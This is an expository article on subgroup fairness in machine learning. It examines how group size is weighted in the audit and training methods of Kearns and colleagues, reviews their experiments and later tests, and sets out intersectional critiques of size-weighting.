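Dividing the usual bound by the group's share gives a meaningful estimate only if that share is at least about √(d/n), while the relative bound needs a share of only about d/n, apart from a logarithm. With d = 11, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the minimum group sizes are about 330 and 11 people in a sample of 10,000, and about 3,300 and 11 in a sample of a million. The first minimum grows with the sample size, even though a group of 330 people is no harder to estimate in a large sample than in a small one.

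The logarithm of n cannot be dropped entirely. *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* gives an example with n equally likely groups that share no members, and a classifier that labels people positive by tossing a coin. The family of groups has a VC dimension of only 1. In a sample of n people, each group has one member on average, but a few have several by chance. With n = 10,000, on average about one group has five or more members who all receive a positive label. Its observed positive rate is 100%, although its true rate is 50%. A low VC dimension therefore does not remove the multiple comparisons problem.

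These theorems show how the error scales, but they do not give usable margins. The bound in the 2019 paper contains a constant of 1,000 under the square root. With d = 11, a sample of 10,000 and 95% confidence, it exceeds 100 percentage points for any group with fewer than about 129,000 members, which is more than the whole sample. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) extends the result to every classifier in a set as well as every group, with smaller constants. Its bound is also tighter when a classifier makes few errors in a group. If the classifier makes none on the group's members in the sample, the margin is inversely proportional to the number of those members instead of to its square root. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) draws the same contrast for training, where the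 faster rate requires that a perfect classifier exists for each group.

### A computational reason for the linear weight

Sampling error therefore justifies a weight of about √α, even for infinite families. Separately, the linear weight makes the worst group easier to find. Suppose a lender approves 40% of all applicants, and each approved person gets a score of 0.6 and each rejected person a score of −0.4. The sum of a group's scores divided by n is the group's share times its signed gap. Each person's score is the same whichever group they are in, so the group with the largest product can be found by searching the family for the rule that selects people with the largest total score.

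A square-root weight also requires dividing the total by the square root of the group's size, so how much a person adds depends on who else is in the group. For this reason, Cherian and Candès kept a linear weight in one of their procedures, which certifies whether each group meets a fixed limit. They acknowledge that a linear weight is not the best scaling for small groups, but it allows an efficient search over some infinite families of groups, such as all age ranges, whereas the rescaled version has to examine every group in turn.

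## How are violations found and a fair classifier trained?

Because the size weight is linear, finding the group with the largest product of share and gap amounts to predicting the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone. Kearns and colleagues use this fact to audit a fixed classifier and then build a training method that repeats the audit many times.

### Auditing as prediction

An auditing algorithm receives a sample of people with their protected attributes and the classifier's decisions about them. If some group's product exceeds γ, the algorithm must, with high probability, return a group whose product is at least a somewhat lower value, γ′. If no group's product exceeds γ′, it must report that the classifier is fair. Anyone can check a returned group by computing its rate.

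The corresponding problem in learning theory is weak agnostic learning. A learning algorithm receives labelled examples and a family of rules. If the best rule has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the algorithm must find a rule with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε. The problem is called agnostic because the algorithm does not assume that any rule fits the labels well, and weak because the rule it finds only has to beat a coin toss by some margin.

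In an audit, the examples are people described by their protected attributes, the labels are the classifier's decisions, and the rules are the groups. Each group g serves as a prediction that the classifier says yes to members and no to everyone else. Write b for the overall rate of positive decisions, α for the group's share and δ for the group's rate minus b. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, prove an identity that amounts to

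Pr[D = g] = αb + (1 − α)(1 − b) + 2αδ.

The first two terms are the accuracy the prediction would have if decisions were independent of membership. The last term is the group's share times its signed gap, doubled because every extra positive decision inside the group means one fewer outside it, and both changes raise accuracy. For a group with a below-average rate, the opposite prediction (no for members, yes for everyone else) gains accuracy in the same way.

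If the classifier's decision is yes for half the population, the first two terms add up to 1/2, and a group with a product of γ predicts the decisions with an accuracy of 1/2 + 2γ. Kearns and colleagues proved slightly looser versions of this link. When b is at most 1/2, a group with a product of γ predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least b + γ. Conversely, when b is at least 1/2, a rule with an accuracy of b + γ yields a group with a product of at least γ/2. Both statements apply at b = 1/2, so auditing and weak agnostic learning are equivalent there, apart from a factor of two in the margins. For false positive rates, the same argument applies, restricted to people who are truly negative.

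A small group therefore gives the search only a weak signal. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them. The group's share times its gap from the overall approval rate is 0.005, so the best prediction of the lender's decisions from membership in this group is right 51% of the time. A group that makes up half of applicants produces the same 51% when its approval rate is just 1 percentage point from the overall rate. If the lender rejected everyone in that half and approved everyone else, the prediction would be right every time.

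### Why auditing is hard in the worst case

An auditor can compute every rate when the list of groups is short, but this becomes difficult when the list is long. In one US Census dataset with 12 protected attributes, combinations of attribute values define about 56 million groups.

Learning theorists had already shown that weak agnostic learning is intractable for several simple families, and the equivalence extends those results to auditing. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, for some populations no algorithm can audit all conjunctions in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The same is true of linear threshold functions and bounded-degree polynomial threshold functions.

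These theorems concern the worst possible population, but Hsu and colleagues prove that auditing all linear threshold groups remains hard even when the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution. Their proof uses a classifier whose decisions alternate between yes and no in narrow stripes along a hidden direction in attribute space. A group whose boundary runs parallel to the stripes can have a noticeable disparity, but the decisions look random to anyone who does not know the direction. Assuming that Learning With Errors, a problem used in cryptography, is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can even tell whether a violation exists.

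The same paper gives a positive result for threshold groups whose boundary passes through the centre of the Gaussian, so that each group contains half the population. For any fixed margin of error, a polynomial-time algorithm can find nearly the largest product among these groups. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that this result can't be improved much. Under the same kind of assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a margin that shrinks even slightly faster than 1/√(log d), where d is the number of attributes. Auditing can therefore be hard even when every group contains half the population, which is a separate difficulty from the weak signal of small groups.

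### Searching with regression

In response to the hardness results, Kearns and colleagues point out that logistic regression, boosting and neural networks often find accurate rules in practice for problems that are intractable in the worst case. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds separately for each population, so a method that learns well on a particular dataset can also audit a classifier on it.

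They state the search as cost-sensitive classification, in which each person has one cost for a label of 0 and another for a label of 1, and the task is to find the rule with the lowest total cost. To look for a group with too many false positives in a sample of n people, the auditor sets the cost of including a truly negative person i at

(FP(D) − D(i)) / n,

where FP(D) is the overall false positive rate and D(i) is the classifier's probability of labelling i positive. Including a truly positive person costs nothing, and neither does leaving anyone out. These costs work like the scores of 0.6 and −0.4 in the earlier lending example, with the sign reversed, so the rule with the lowest total cost is the group with the largest excess. To find groups with too few false positives, the auditor reverses the signs and searches again.

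The experiments use linear regressions to predict the two costs from the protected attributes. The group consists of everyone whose predicted cost of inclusion is lower than their predicted cost of exclusion. This is fast, but it can miss the worst group because least-squares regression minimises the squared error of the predicted costs instead of the group's total cost. If it returns a group with a large product, counting confirms the violation, but a violation may still exist if it returns nothing. In their 2018 study, Kearns and colleagues therefore describe any unfairness found this way as a lower bound on the true unfairness.

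### From a constrained problem to a game

Training starts from the problem of finding the classifier with the lowest error rate, subject to the constraint that share times gap is at most γ for every group in the family. The version described here uses false positive rates, but the method also works for statistical parity and false negative rates.

The solution may be a randomised classifier, which draws one ordinary classifier at random for each decision. Its error rate and false positive rates are averages of the ordinary classifiers' rates, weighted by the probability of drawing each one, so the objective and constraints are linear in these probabilities. A solution always exists if the available classifiers include one that gives everyone the same label. The number of constraints is finite even for an infinite family of groups, because the family can divide a fixed dataset in only finitely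 many ways.

The standard way to handle such constraints is to turn them into penalties. For each group g, let s = +1 stand for the complaint that its false positive rate is too high, and s = −1 for the complaint that it is too low. Each complaint gets a non-negative multiplier λ(g, s), and the objective becomes the Lagrangian

error(D) + Σ λ(g, s) × (s × α_FP(g) × [FP(D, g) − FP(D)] − γ),

where the sum runs over all groups and both directions, and FP(D, g) is the false positive rate inside the group. A complaint adds to the objective only if the group's product exceeds γ in that direction.

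This defines a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The Learner chooses a classifier to make the expression small, and the Auditor chooses multipliers to make it large, subject to a limit C on their total. Because the expression is linear in the multipliers, the Auditor's best response is to put all of C on the most violated group, or to set every multiplier to zero if no group exceeds the tolerance. Finding the most violated group is the same auditing problem as before.

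At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Kearns and colleagues prove that if neither can gain more than ν, the Learner's randomised classifier has an error rate within 2ν of the best possible, and every group's product is at most

γ + (1 + 2ν)/C.

The experiments used C = 10. At that value, the guarantee permits products up to about 0.1 above the tolerance, so a group making up a fifth of the population could have a gap of 50 points. To limit the excess to 0.005, C would have to be at least 200.

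The bound is pessimistic, though, because the proof uses only the fact that error rates lie between 0 and 1. The same steps show that the excess is at most (p + 2ν)/C, where p is how much the fairness constraints raise the lowest achievable error rate. If p is 0.1, the excess at C = 10 is at most about 0.01. Larger values of C also did not qualitatively change the reported results.

### The Learner's costs

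The Learner's best response is a cost-sensitive problem as well. Suppose the dataset has n people, and let q(g) be the group's share of the truly negative people. Write h(i) = 1 if classifier h labels person i positive and 0 otherwise. Each truly negative person whom h labels positive adds 1/n to the error rate. The penalty term for a group is

α_FP(g) × [FP(h, g) − FP(h)].

Its first part, α_FP(g) × FP(h, g), is the number of false positives in the group divided by n. Its second part, α_FP(g) × FP(h), is q(g) times the number of all false positives, divided by n. The difference can be written as a sum over truly negative people,

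(1/n) × Σ (1[i in g] − q(g)) × h(i),

where 1[i in g] is 1 for members and 0 for others. Labelling a truly negative person i positive therefore costs the Learner

(1/n) × (1 + Σ λ(g, s) × s × (1[i in g] − q(g))).

Labelling a truly positive person positive has a cost of −1/n, since it avoids an error, and a negative label costs nothing for anyone.

Suppose the Auditor puts all of C on a group with too many false positives, and the group includes a fraction q of all truly negative people. Each false positive inside the group then adds (1 + C(1 − q))/n to the Learner's loss, and each one outside adds (1 − Cq)/n. The outside amount is smaller because those false positives raise the overall rate, which narrows the gap between it and the group's rate. With C = 10 and q = 1/2, the amounts are 6/n inside and −4/n outside. The Learner can therefore reduce its loss by labelling truly negative people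 outside the group positive, so early classifiers can swing from one extreme to the other.

### Two ways to play the game

Kearns and colleagues give two algorithms for approaching the equilibrium. In the first, the Learner uses a method called Follow the Perturbed Leader. In each round, it adds up the losses from all the groups the Auditor has chosen so far, adds random noise to each person's loss, and picks the classifier with the lowest total loss. The Auditor responds to the resulting distribution of classifiers, which it estimates from many random draws. The Learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single classifier in hindsight. This grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round tends to zero. By a 1996 theorem of Freund and Schapire, the players' average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium.

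The number of rounds is polynomial, provided that both players can solve their cost-sensitive problems exactly. The algorithm sets it at

4 × √n × ln(2/δ) / ν⁴,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For 2,000 people, ν = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 106 million rounds. Halving ν multiplies the number by 16.

The second algorithm, used in the paper's experiments, is fictitious play. It adds no noise, and each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. The Learner picks the classifier with the lowest sum of error and average penalty over the groups the Auditor has found so far. The Auditor then finds the group with the largest product under the average of all the Learner's classifiers, including the newest. The final result is that average, a randomised classifier that gives each round's choice equal weight.

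Fictitious play converges in every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but possibly very slowly. If the players have m and n strategies, the classical proof guarantees only that the error after t rounds is at most on the order of t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten strategies each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving the error could take about 260,000 times as many rounds. In the fairness game, every available classifier and every group is a strategy, so m + n is too large for this bound to be useful in practice.

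In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate of t^(−1/2), at which halving the error takes four times as many rounds. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved this for games in which an adversary breaks ties between equally good responses. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) then gave a game with ten strategies per player in which fictitious play converges no faster than t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first step. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) extends this result to arbitrarily slow polynomial rates.

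In 2018 Kearns and colleagues mentioned the conjecture of fast convergence when explaining their choice of algorithm. The conjecture is false in general, but the counterexamples are specially constructed and do not prove that the fairness game converges slowly. In their experiments, convergence varied between datasets. A developer can audit the average classifier and measure its error rate after any round, without waiting for convergence. These checks cannot rule out a more accurate classifier that meets the same constraints or, if the Auditor is heuristic, a missed violation.

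### Two rounds by hand

An example shows how the game treats a tiny group even if both players respond perfectly. Suppose a city of 10,000 people uses a classifier to select residents for a fraud check, and half the residents are truly negative. The group family contains the four combinations of ethnicity and age and the four marginal groups. The tolerance is γ = 0.005, so any group may have up to 50 false positives too many or too few. The limit on the multipliers is C = 2.

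Among younger members of the ethnic majority, 900 people share a warning sign, of whom 600 are truly positive and 300 truly negative. The older minority consists of 100 people, 60 truly positive and 40 truly negative, and the data contain nothing that distinguishes the positives from the negatives. In each of the other two combinations of age and ethnicity, the Learner flags the same set of people every round. Nearly all of them are truly positive, but 80 are false positives. Flagging anyone else is never worthwhile.

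Round 1 has no penalties, so the Learner only minimises errors. It flags all 900 younger majority members with the warning sign, because more of those flags are correct (600) than wrong (300). It also flags all 100 members of the older minority. The overall false positive rate is 10%. In the table, a group's excess is its number of false positives minus the number it would have at the overall rate.

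| Combination | Truly negative | False positives, round 1 | Excess, round 1 | False positives, average of rounds 1 and 2 | Excess, average of rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger majority | 1,000 | 300 | +200 | 150 | +80 |
| Older majority | 2,000 | 80 | −120 | 80 | −60 |
| Younger minority | 1,960 | 80 | −116 | 80 | −57 |
| Older minority | 40 | 40 | +36 | 40 | +37 |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 350 | 0 |

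The older minority has a false positive rate of 100%, by far the highest, but the Auditor selects the younger majority, whose rate is 30%. The younger majority's excess of 200 gives a product of 0.02, while the older minority's excess of 36 gives only 0.0036. The marginal groups do not help the older minority either, because their excesses, which are sums of the figures in the table, are at most 84 in either direction.

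In round 2, the younger majority's share of the truly negative people is q = 0.2. A false positive in that group now counts as 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 errors for the Learner, and a false positive anywhere else counts as 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Flagging the 900 people would avoid 600 errors but add 300 × 2.6 = 780, so the Learner stops flagging them. Flagging everyone in the older minority still avoids 60 errors, and the false positives there now count as 24 errors instead of 40. The penalty for the younger majority has made flagging the older minority even more attractive.

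The Auditor now examines the average of the two classifiers and again selects the younger majority, which still has the largest excess, at 80. In round 3 the Learner repeats its previous choice, which lowers that group's average excess to 40. Every group's product is now below 0.005, so the Auditor has no group left to penalise. The average classifier has an overall false positive rate of 6%, but it still flags all 40 truly negative members of the older minority every time.

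Further rounds cannot change this, because 40 truly negative people out of 10,000 are too few to exceed the tolerance at any false positive rate. If the Auditor had selected the older minority after round 1, each false positive in that group would have carried a penalty of almost 3 errors, and the Learner would have stopped flagging the group. That would have added only 20 errors among the 10,000 people, compared with the 300 added in round 2 to correct the younger majority.

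### Exact auditing with mixed-integer optimisation

Exact search removes the risk that a heuristic misses the group with the largest fairness violation. Mixed-integer optimisation handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers prove bounds on how good any candidate in a set could be and use them to rule out whole sets, so they can often find a provably best solution without checking every candidate. The running time is still exponential in the worst case.

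*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses a solver to find the group with the largest disparity among groups defined by conjunctions of attribute values. Each attribute value has a variable that is 1 if the value is part of the group's definition and 0 if not. Linear constraints ensure that a person counts as a member exactly when they meet every condition in the definition. For linear threshold groups, the formulation needs a yes-or-no variable for each person instead of each attribute value, which makes the search much slower.

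One of the measures it uses comes from Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*. The maximum subgroup discrepancy compares two populations and reports the largest difference in any group's share between them. When the two populations are the people a classifier accepts and the people it rejects, a group's discrepancy is

|Pr[g = 1 | D = 1] − Pr[g = 1 | D = 0]|.

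*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that this equals the group's share times its gap, divided by Pr[D = 1] × Pr[D = 0]. The divisor is the same for every group, so the discrepancy ranks groups in the same order as the product does, and a group's size still counts in full. In the city example after round 1, the discrepancy among truly negative people is 0.44 for the younger majority and 0.08 for the older minority. An exact solver would therefore pass over the older minority, as the Auditor did.

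The divisor changes what a fixed limit permits. Consider again the lender who approves 5% of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of them. The product is exactly 0.005, which is within the tolerance. For a classifier that makes positive decisions half the time, γ = 0.005 is equivalent to a discrepancy limit of 0.02. The lender would exceed that limit, with a discrepancy of about 0.105, because the group makes up none of the approved applicants and 10.5% of the rejected ones. A limit on discrepancy is thus stricter than one on the product when positive decisions are rare, but the extra strictness is the same for groups of every size.

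The paper tested the search on five Census datasets from California, using samples of 50,000 people and treating the true labels as the decisions of a perfect classifier. For conjunctions, the solver found the worst group in every dataset and proved that it was the worst within ten minutes. For linear threshold groups, it could not always prove this within the limit of 10,000 seconds, but it consistently found groups with notably larger products than those found by GerryFair, the software version of Kearns and colleagues' method. Someone relying on GerryFair's regression search could therefore judge a classifier fair when a larger violation exists.

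Conjunctions also make the result easier to understand. In a dataset on commuting times, the worst conjunction was white women. In the same dataset, the search found a linear threshold group whose formula had 18 coefficients, so a reader cannot easily tell who belongs to it.

Training starts with no fairness constraints. Whenever the solver finds a candidate classifier, a second search looks for a group that exceeds the tolerance. If it finds one, the method adds a constraint for that group and the solver continues. At most 47 groups needed constraints in any run, even when there were millions of groups. The resulting linear classifiers met the tolerance almost exactly on the training data. On new data, the worst product sometimes exceeded the tolerance, but mostly by less than half. Constraining the discrepancy itself worked less well because it adds variables for every person in the dataset.

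Exact search can also err. If the solver reaches its time limit, its result is only a lower bound, like the regression heuristic's. Hsu and colleagues also warn that commercial solvers gain speed from numerical shortcuts and pruning rules that can make them wrongly report that no solution exists, which in an audit would mean certifying an unfair classifier.

The same formulation could search for large gaps in small groups. It includes an optional minimum group size, which the experiments set to zero. If an auditor fixed the exact number of members, the share would be constant, so the group with the largest product of share and gap would also have the largest gap. Repeating the search for a range of sizes would give the largest gap for each size, and the auditor could then apply a square-root weight or any other. This would take one search per size instead of one in total, and the auditor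 would still have to correct for multiple comparisons.

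## What happened when the method was tried on real data?

Kearns and colleagues tested their training method in two studies in 2018, using fictitious play and the regression heuristics. In both, the method greatly reduced the largest product of a group's share and its gap, usually with a modest loss of accuracy. But they trained and evaluated each classifier on the same records, and they did not report how small groups fared.

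### A first test on crime rates

The first study used Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 records, each describing a US community rather than a person. The classifier used 122 features to predict whether a community was among the 30% with the highest rates of violent crime. Labeling every community low-crime would be wrong 30% of the time, so a useful classifier has to do better. A false positive is a community that the classifier wrongly labels high-crime.

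Kearns and colleagues treated 18 of the features as protected. Most concern race, for example the percentage of Black residents, the average income of each racial group and the racial make-up of the police force. These features take continuous values, so they can define very many groups. The group family consisted of all linear threshold functions of the 18 features.

They first checked whether constraints on marginal groups would be enough. Splitting each protected feature at its mean gave 36 marginal groups. They then trained a classifier with a method by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues, which equalises false positive rates across a short list of groups. After 13 rounds, the gap was below 0.03 in all 36 groups.

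The Auditor then searched the linear threshold groups and found one with a weight of 0.674 and a false positive rate 0.26 above the overall rate. The group consists roughly of communities where the police force has a relatively high share of Black or Hispanic officers, or a relatively low share of Asian officers. This is fairness gerrymandering in real data, but the group contains well over half of the communities, so the example does not show that the method can find unfairness towards a small minority.

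The size of the violation is also uncertain. Kearns and colleagues do not say whether the weight counts all communities or only the truly negative ones. They describe the gap as a 61% increase, which implies an overall false positive rate of about 43%. Since 70% of communities are truly negative, false positives alone would make the classifier wrong about 30% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that its error was not far above the unconstrained optimum.

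Kearns and colleagues next trained classifiers with their own method, using tolerances from 0 to 0.029. Most runs had levelled off after 50,000 rounds, and most had roughly converged after 100,000. Each round produced a classifier with an error rate and a largest detected product. They kept the classifiers that no other classifier beat on both measures, a set known as the Pareto frontier. It ran from an error rate of 0.21 with no detected unfairness to an error rate of 0.12 with a largest product of 0.025. Removing all detected unfairness therefore halved the classifier's advantage in accuracy over labelling every community low-crime.

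### Four datasets

The second study added three datasets about individual people.

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected features | Error rate if everyone gets the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18 | 30% |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | 49% |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | 47% |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3 | 50% |

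The Law School and Adult datasets were originally much larger, but one label was far more common than the other, so Kearns and colleagues drew random subsets with roughly equal numbers of each label. This left little data on small groups. The Adult subset probably contains fewer than 25 of the 555 young Black women in the full dataset.

On Communities and Crime, the method reduced the largest product from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rate rose from 0.12 to 0.16. The worst group initially had about 52 too many or too few communities counted as false positives, and after training no detected group was off by more than about 10. The trained classifier made about 80 more errors overall. On Student, the method removed all detected unfairness and raised the error rate by only 2 percentage points.

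Convergence varied by dataset. On Law School, the method settled within thousands of rounds. On Adult, the error rate was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds, and a stricter tolerance did not reliably raise it. The method also converged poorly on Student. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the imperfect heuristics caused these problems, but they still regard the method as a useful search tool.

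They again compared their method with Agarwal and colleagues' method for marginal groups. On Law School, the marginal constraints reduced subgroup unfairness almost as well as the subgroup constraints did. On the other three datasets, the marginal constraints did much worse. On Student, for example, the marginal method never got the largest product below 0.002, even when error rose by more than 3 points. Law School's small number of protected features doesn't seem to explain why marginal constraints were enough there, because Adult has even fewer and the difference between the two methods was large.

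In a few cases, the marginal method produced a classifier slightly better than any on the subgroup method's frontier. This would be impossible if both methods solved their problems exactly, so the frontiers only approximate the best available trade-offs.

### Checking the Auditor by brute force

Kearns and colleagues ran a simpler version of the Communities and Crime experiment to test whether the heuristic Auditor was missing violations. They used only two protected features, the percentages of white and Black residents. They defined each group by giving each feature a weight between −1 and 1, in steps of 0.1, and including the communities whose weighted total was at least zero. They checked all 400 resulting groups in every round.

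Before any fairness penalty, the largest product was 0.028, and 61% of the groups had a product above 0.02. Communities with many white and few Black residents had higher false positive rates. This pattern had reversed by round 7 and reversed again by round 13. The swings then became smaller, and by round 1,301 every group's product was below 0.0028.

In this experiment, training with the heuristic Auditor reduced unfairness across all the groups that the brute-force check covered. But many of the 400 groups in that check were duplicates, because doubling both weights leaves a group unchanged. Searching combinations of two features is also far easier than searching combinations of 18. In the Census data described earlier, which have more protected features, an exact solver found worse groups than the heuristic did.

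### What the results mean for a 1% group

Kearns and colleagues convert these products into gaps for a 10% group, and the table adds the gaps for a 1% group. Only a group's truly negative members count toward either percentage.

| Stage of the Communities and Crime experiments | Largest product | Largest possible gap, 10% group | Largest possible gap, 1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 protected features, before training | 0.026 | 26 points | no limit |
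| 18 protected features, after training | under 0.005 | under 5 points | under 50 points |
| Two protected features, before training | 0.028 | 28 points | no limit |
| Two protected features, after training | under 0.0028 | under 2.8 points | under 28 points |

A group that makes up one per cent of the dataset contains about 20 communities. After training with 18 protected features, the classifier could still wrongly label almost 10 more of those 20 communities high-crime than it would at the overall rate. This is an upper limit, and the real gap may have been much smaller. Kearns and colleagues report the largest product of group size and gap, not the gaps in small groups, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether training helped or harmed those groups.

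The results also apply only to the records used for training. Kearns and colleagues treated each dataset as the whole population because they wanted to study how the algorithm behaves. They expected the method to generalise better than its worst-case theoretical guarantees and left tests on new data to future work.

On new data, sampling error alone could undo much of the improvement. Suppose the 1,994 communities were a random sample from a larger population and the overall false positive rate were 10%. For a group containing half of the truly negative communities, the product would have a standard error of about 0.003. A new sample of the same size would often show a product above 0.0028, even if the classifier treated every group alike.

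### Tests on new data

La Cava and Moore (2020), in *Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers*, compared GerryFair with genetic programming, which generates many candidate formulas and repeatedly selects and recombines the better ones. They used the same four datasets, splitting each in half at random 50 times to train on one half and test on the other. They scored each method's set of classifiers by how good a range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness it offered.

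Every version of genetic programming had a higher median score than GerryFair on all four datasets. Even the initial random formulas, before any selection, did better than GerryFair. But La Cava and Moore ran GerryFair for only 100 rounds, while Kearns and colleagues had needed thousands on the Law School dataset. La Cava and Moore also used tolerances up to 1, although values above 0.25 have no effect. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what GerryFair can achieve in a longer run.

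For every method, only a fraction of the classifiers still offered the best available trade-offs on the test data. La Cava and Moore took this as a sign that most had overfitted in accuracy, fairness or both. They also warned that the worst-treated group may differ between the training data and the test data. Their fairness measure was the largest product found by Kearns and colleagues' heuristic Auditor, so it too gave small groups little weight.

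*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* reports a larger test, comparing GerryFair with training by an exact solver on five Census datasets. Each run trained on 10,000 records and tested on another 10,000. GerryFair was allowed up to 2,880 rounds, which often took almost twice the solver's four-hour limit. The solver-based method often matched or exceeded GerryFair's accuracy and kept unfairness within the tolerance more reliably. On a dataset about public health coverage, GerryFair was less accurate and exceeded the tolerance even on its own training data.

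The tolerance was 0.01 for four of the datasets and 0.005 for the fifth, where a classifier trained without fairness constraints already met 0.01. At 0.01, in a test set of 10,000, a group with up to 100 people whose true label is negative passes automatically, so meeting the tolerance would not protect it.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* compares its method, DRAF, with a rewritten version of GerryFair, because GerryFair's official code does not support statistical parity. The rewritten version adds a penalty for the worst combination of attributes and trains by gradient descent instead of playing the game. It performed about as well as DRAF on test data from Adult and a Dutch census dataset. On Communities and Crime, DRAF was better at equalising rates across marginal groups.

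That difference probably reflects the choice of groups more than the original algorithm. After the researchers converted the 18 protected features to yes-or-no values, the 1,994 communities fell into 1,180 combinations, with fewer than two communities in each on average. All but five combinations contained at most 1% of the communities, so their products were tiny whatever the classifier did. The rewritten GerryFair constrained only these combinations, while DRAF also constrained the marginal groups. Kearns and colleagues' original family of linear threshold groups includes the marginal groups too.

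None of these comparisons reports GerryFair's test results by group size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, from November 2026, compares seven fairness methods, not including GerryFair, on held-out data from five datasets. The paper's version of the Adult dataset has 228 intersectional groups. They average about 20 training records each, of which about five are truly positive.

The closest available evidence comes from a further experiment with DRAF. The researchers divided groups into small, medium and large, and compared each group's disparity on test data with and without fairness training. Large groups consistently benefited. Medium-sized groups benefited only if the minimum size for including a group in training was low enough. For small groups, the changes varied widely but centred on no improvement or a slightly larger disparity, and lowering the minimum size did not help.

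## Does weighting by size wrong minority groups?

Training for subgroup fairness succeeds once every group's share of the population multiplied by its gap is within the tolerance, even if some small groups become worse off. Critics argue that this standard fails the people who most need protection. Its defenders can reply that nobody can measure the treatment of tiny groups precisely, and that weighting by size counts every wrongly treated person equally.

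### Protecting minorities as a requirement

Foulds and colleagues derive five criteria for a fairness definition from intersectionality, the line of feminist and legal scholarship that Crenshaw named. The definition should consider several protected attributes, protect every combination of their values, and also protect groups defined by a single attribute. It should protect minority groups, because discrimination often affects them most. It should also correct systematic differences between groups that stem from structural oppression. With a suitable family of groups, the statistical parity form of subgroup fairness meets four of these criteria. In their view, weighting by group size makes it fail the criterion of protecting minority groups.

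Their example has a majority whose members have an 80% chance of a positive decision and a minority whose members have a 10% chance. The two rates stay fixed while the minority's share of the population, p, varies. The overall rate is 0.8 − 0.7p, so the minority's gap is 0.7(1 − p). Multiplying by the share gives

0.7 × p × (1 − p).

| Minority share | Overall rate | Minority's gap | Share times gap |
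|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 35 points | 0.175 |
| 20% | 66% | 56 points | 0.112 |
| 10% | 73% | 63 points | 0.063 |
| 1% | 79.3% | 69.3 points | 0.007 |
| 0.5% | 79.7% | 69.7 points | 0.003 |

As the minority shrinks from half the population to 1%, its gap doubles because the overall rate moves towards the majority's. But the gap multiplied by the minority's share of the population falls by a factor of 25. At a tolerance of 0.01, a developer would have to change the classifier when the minority is half the population but not when it is 1%, although every member of the minority has the same 10% chance in both cases.

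Foulds and colleagues found the same tendency in the Adult income data. They calculated the product for each group defined by race, sex and US or foreign nationality, and larger groups tended to have larger products. A small minority will therefore rarely be the worst group, which determines a classifier's score. This is partly because the product includes the group's share, but the small groups in the data also did not have large enough gaps to make up for their size.

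They also measured how unevenly these scores were spread across the population, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is 0 when every group has the same score. On the Adult and COMPAS data, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.38 for the size-weighted product and from 0.10 to 0.15 for their own measure, differential fairness, which does not weight groups by size.

A training experiment by Foulds and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained a neural network on the COMPAS data with a penalty on the largest size-weighted product. The penalty reduced that product but did not improve the scores of small groups, whereas a penalty on differential fairness improved the scores of groups of all sizes. They used gradient descent instead of Kearns and colleagues' game, so the result is better evidence about weighting by size than about the original algorithm.

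### A lower standard for smaller groups

Himmelreich and colleagues base their objection on a principle they call minimal justice, under which a standard of fairness should not be lower for certain groups, such as those with a history of discrimination. The principle is a weak form of prioritarianism, the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Prioritarianism would give disadvantaged groups extra weight, while minimal justice requires only that they get no less weight than others. Any definition of fairness with the same limit for every group therefore satisfies it.

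Subgroup fairness instead allows larger gaps for smaller groups and sets no limit for the smallest. A small share of a population can still be many people. In a country of 100 million, a tolerance of γ = 0.005 permits any treatment of a group of 500,000.

As Himmelreich and colleagues state, the argument also depends on the factual premise that some small groups are disadvantaged. Size and disadvantage do not always go together, since women are about half of most populations and some small groups, such as the very rich, are privileged. But one small group that has suffered discrimination is enough for the definition to violate minimal justice, because the size weight takes no account of a group's history.

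Disadvantaged groups also tend to be under-represented in data, which makes them look smaller than they are. Roy and colleagues similarly object that developers estimate a group's share from data that may represent groups badly. Suppose a group is 5% of the population but only 1% of a dataset. At γ = 0.005, its true share would allow a gap of 10 percentage points, while its share of the dataset would allow 50.

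The false positive form counts only a group's truly negative members, so disadvantage can itself weaken the group's protection. If heavier policing raises a group's recorded reoffending rate from 50% to 80%, the share of the group that counts falls from 50% to 20%, and the gap allowed for the members who did not reoffend becomes two and a half times as large.

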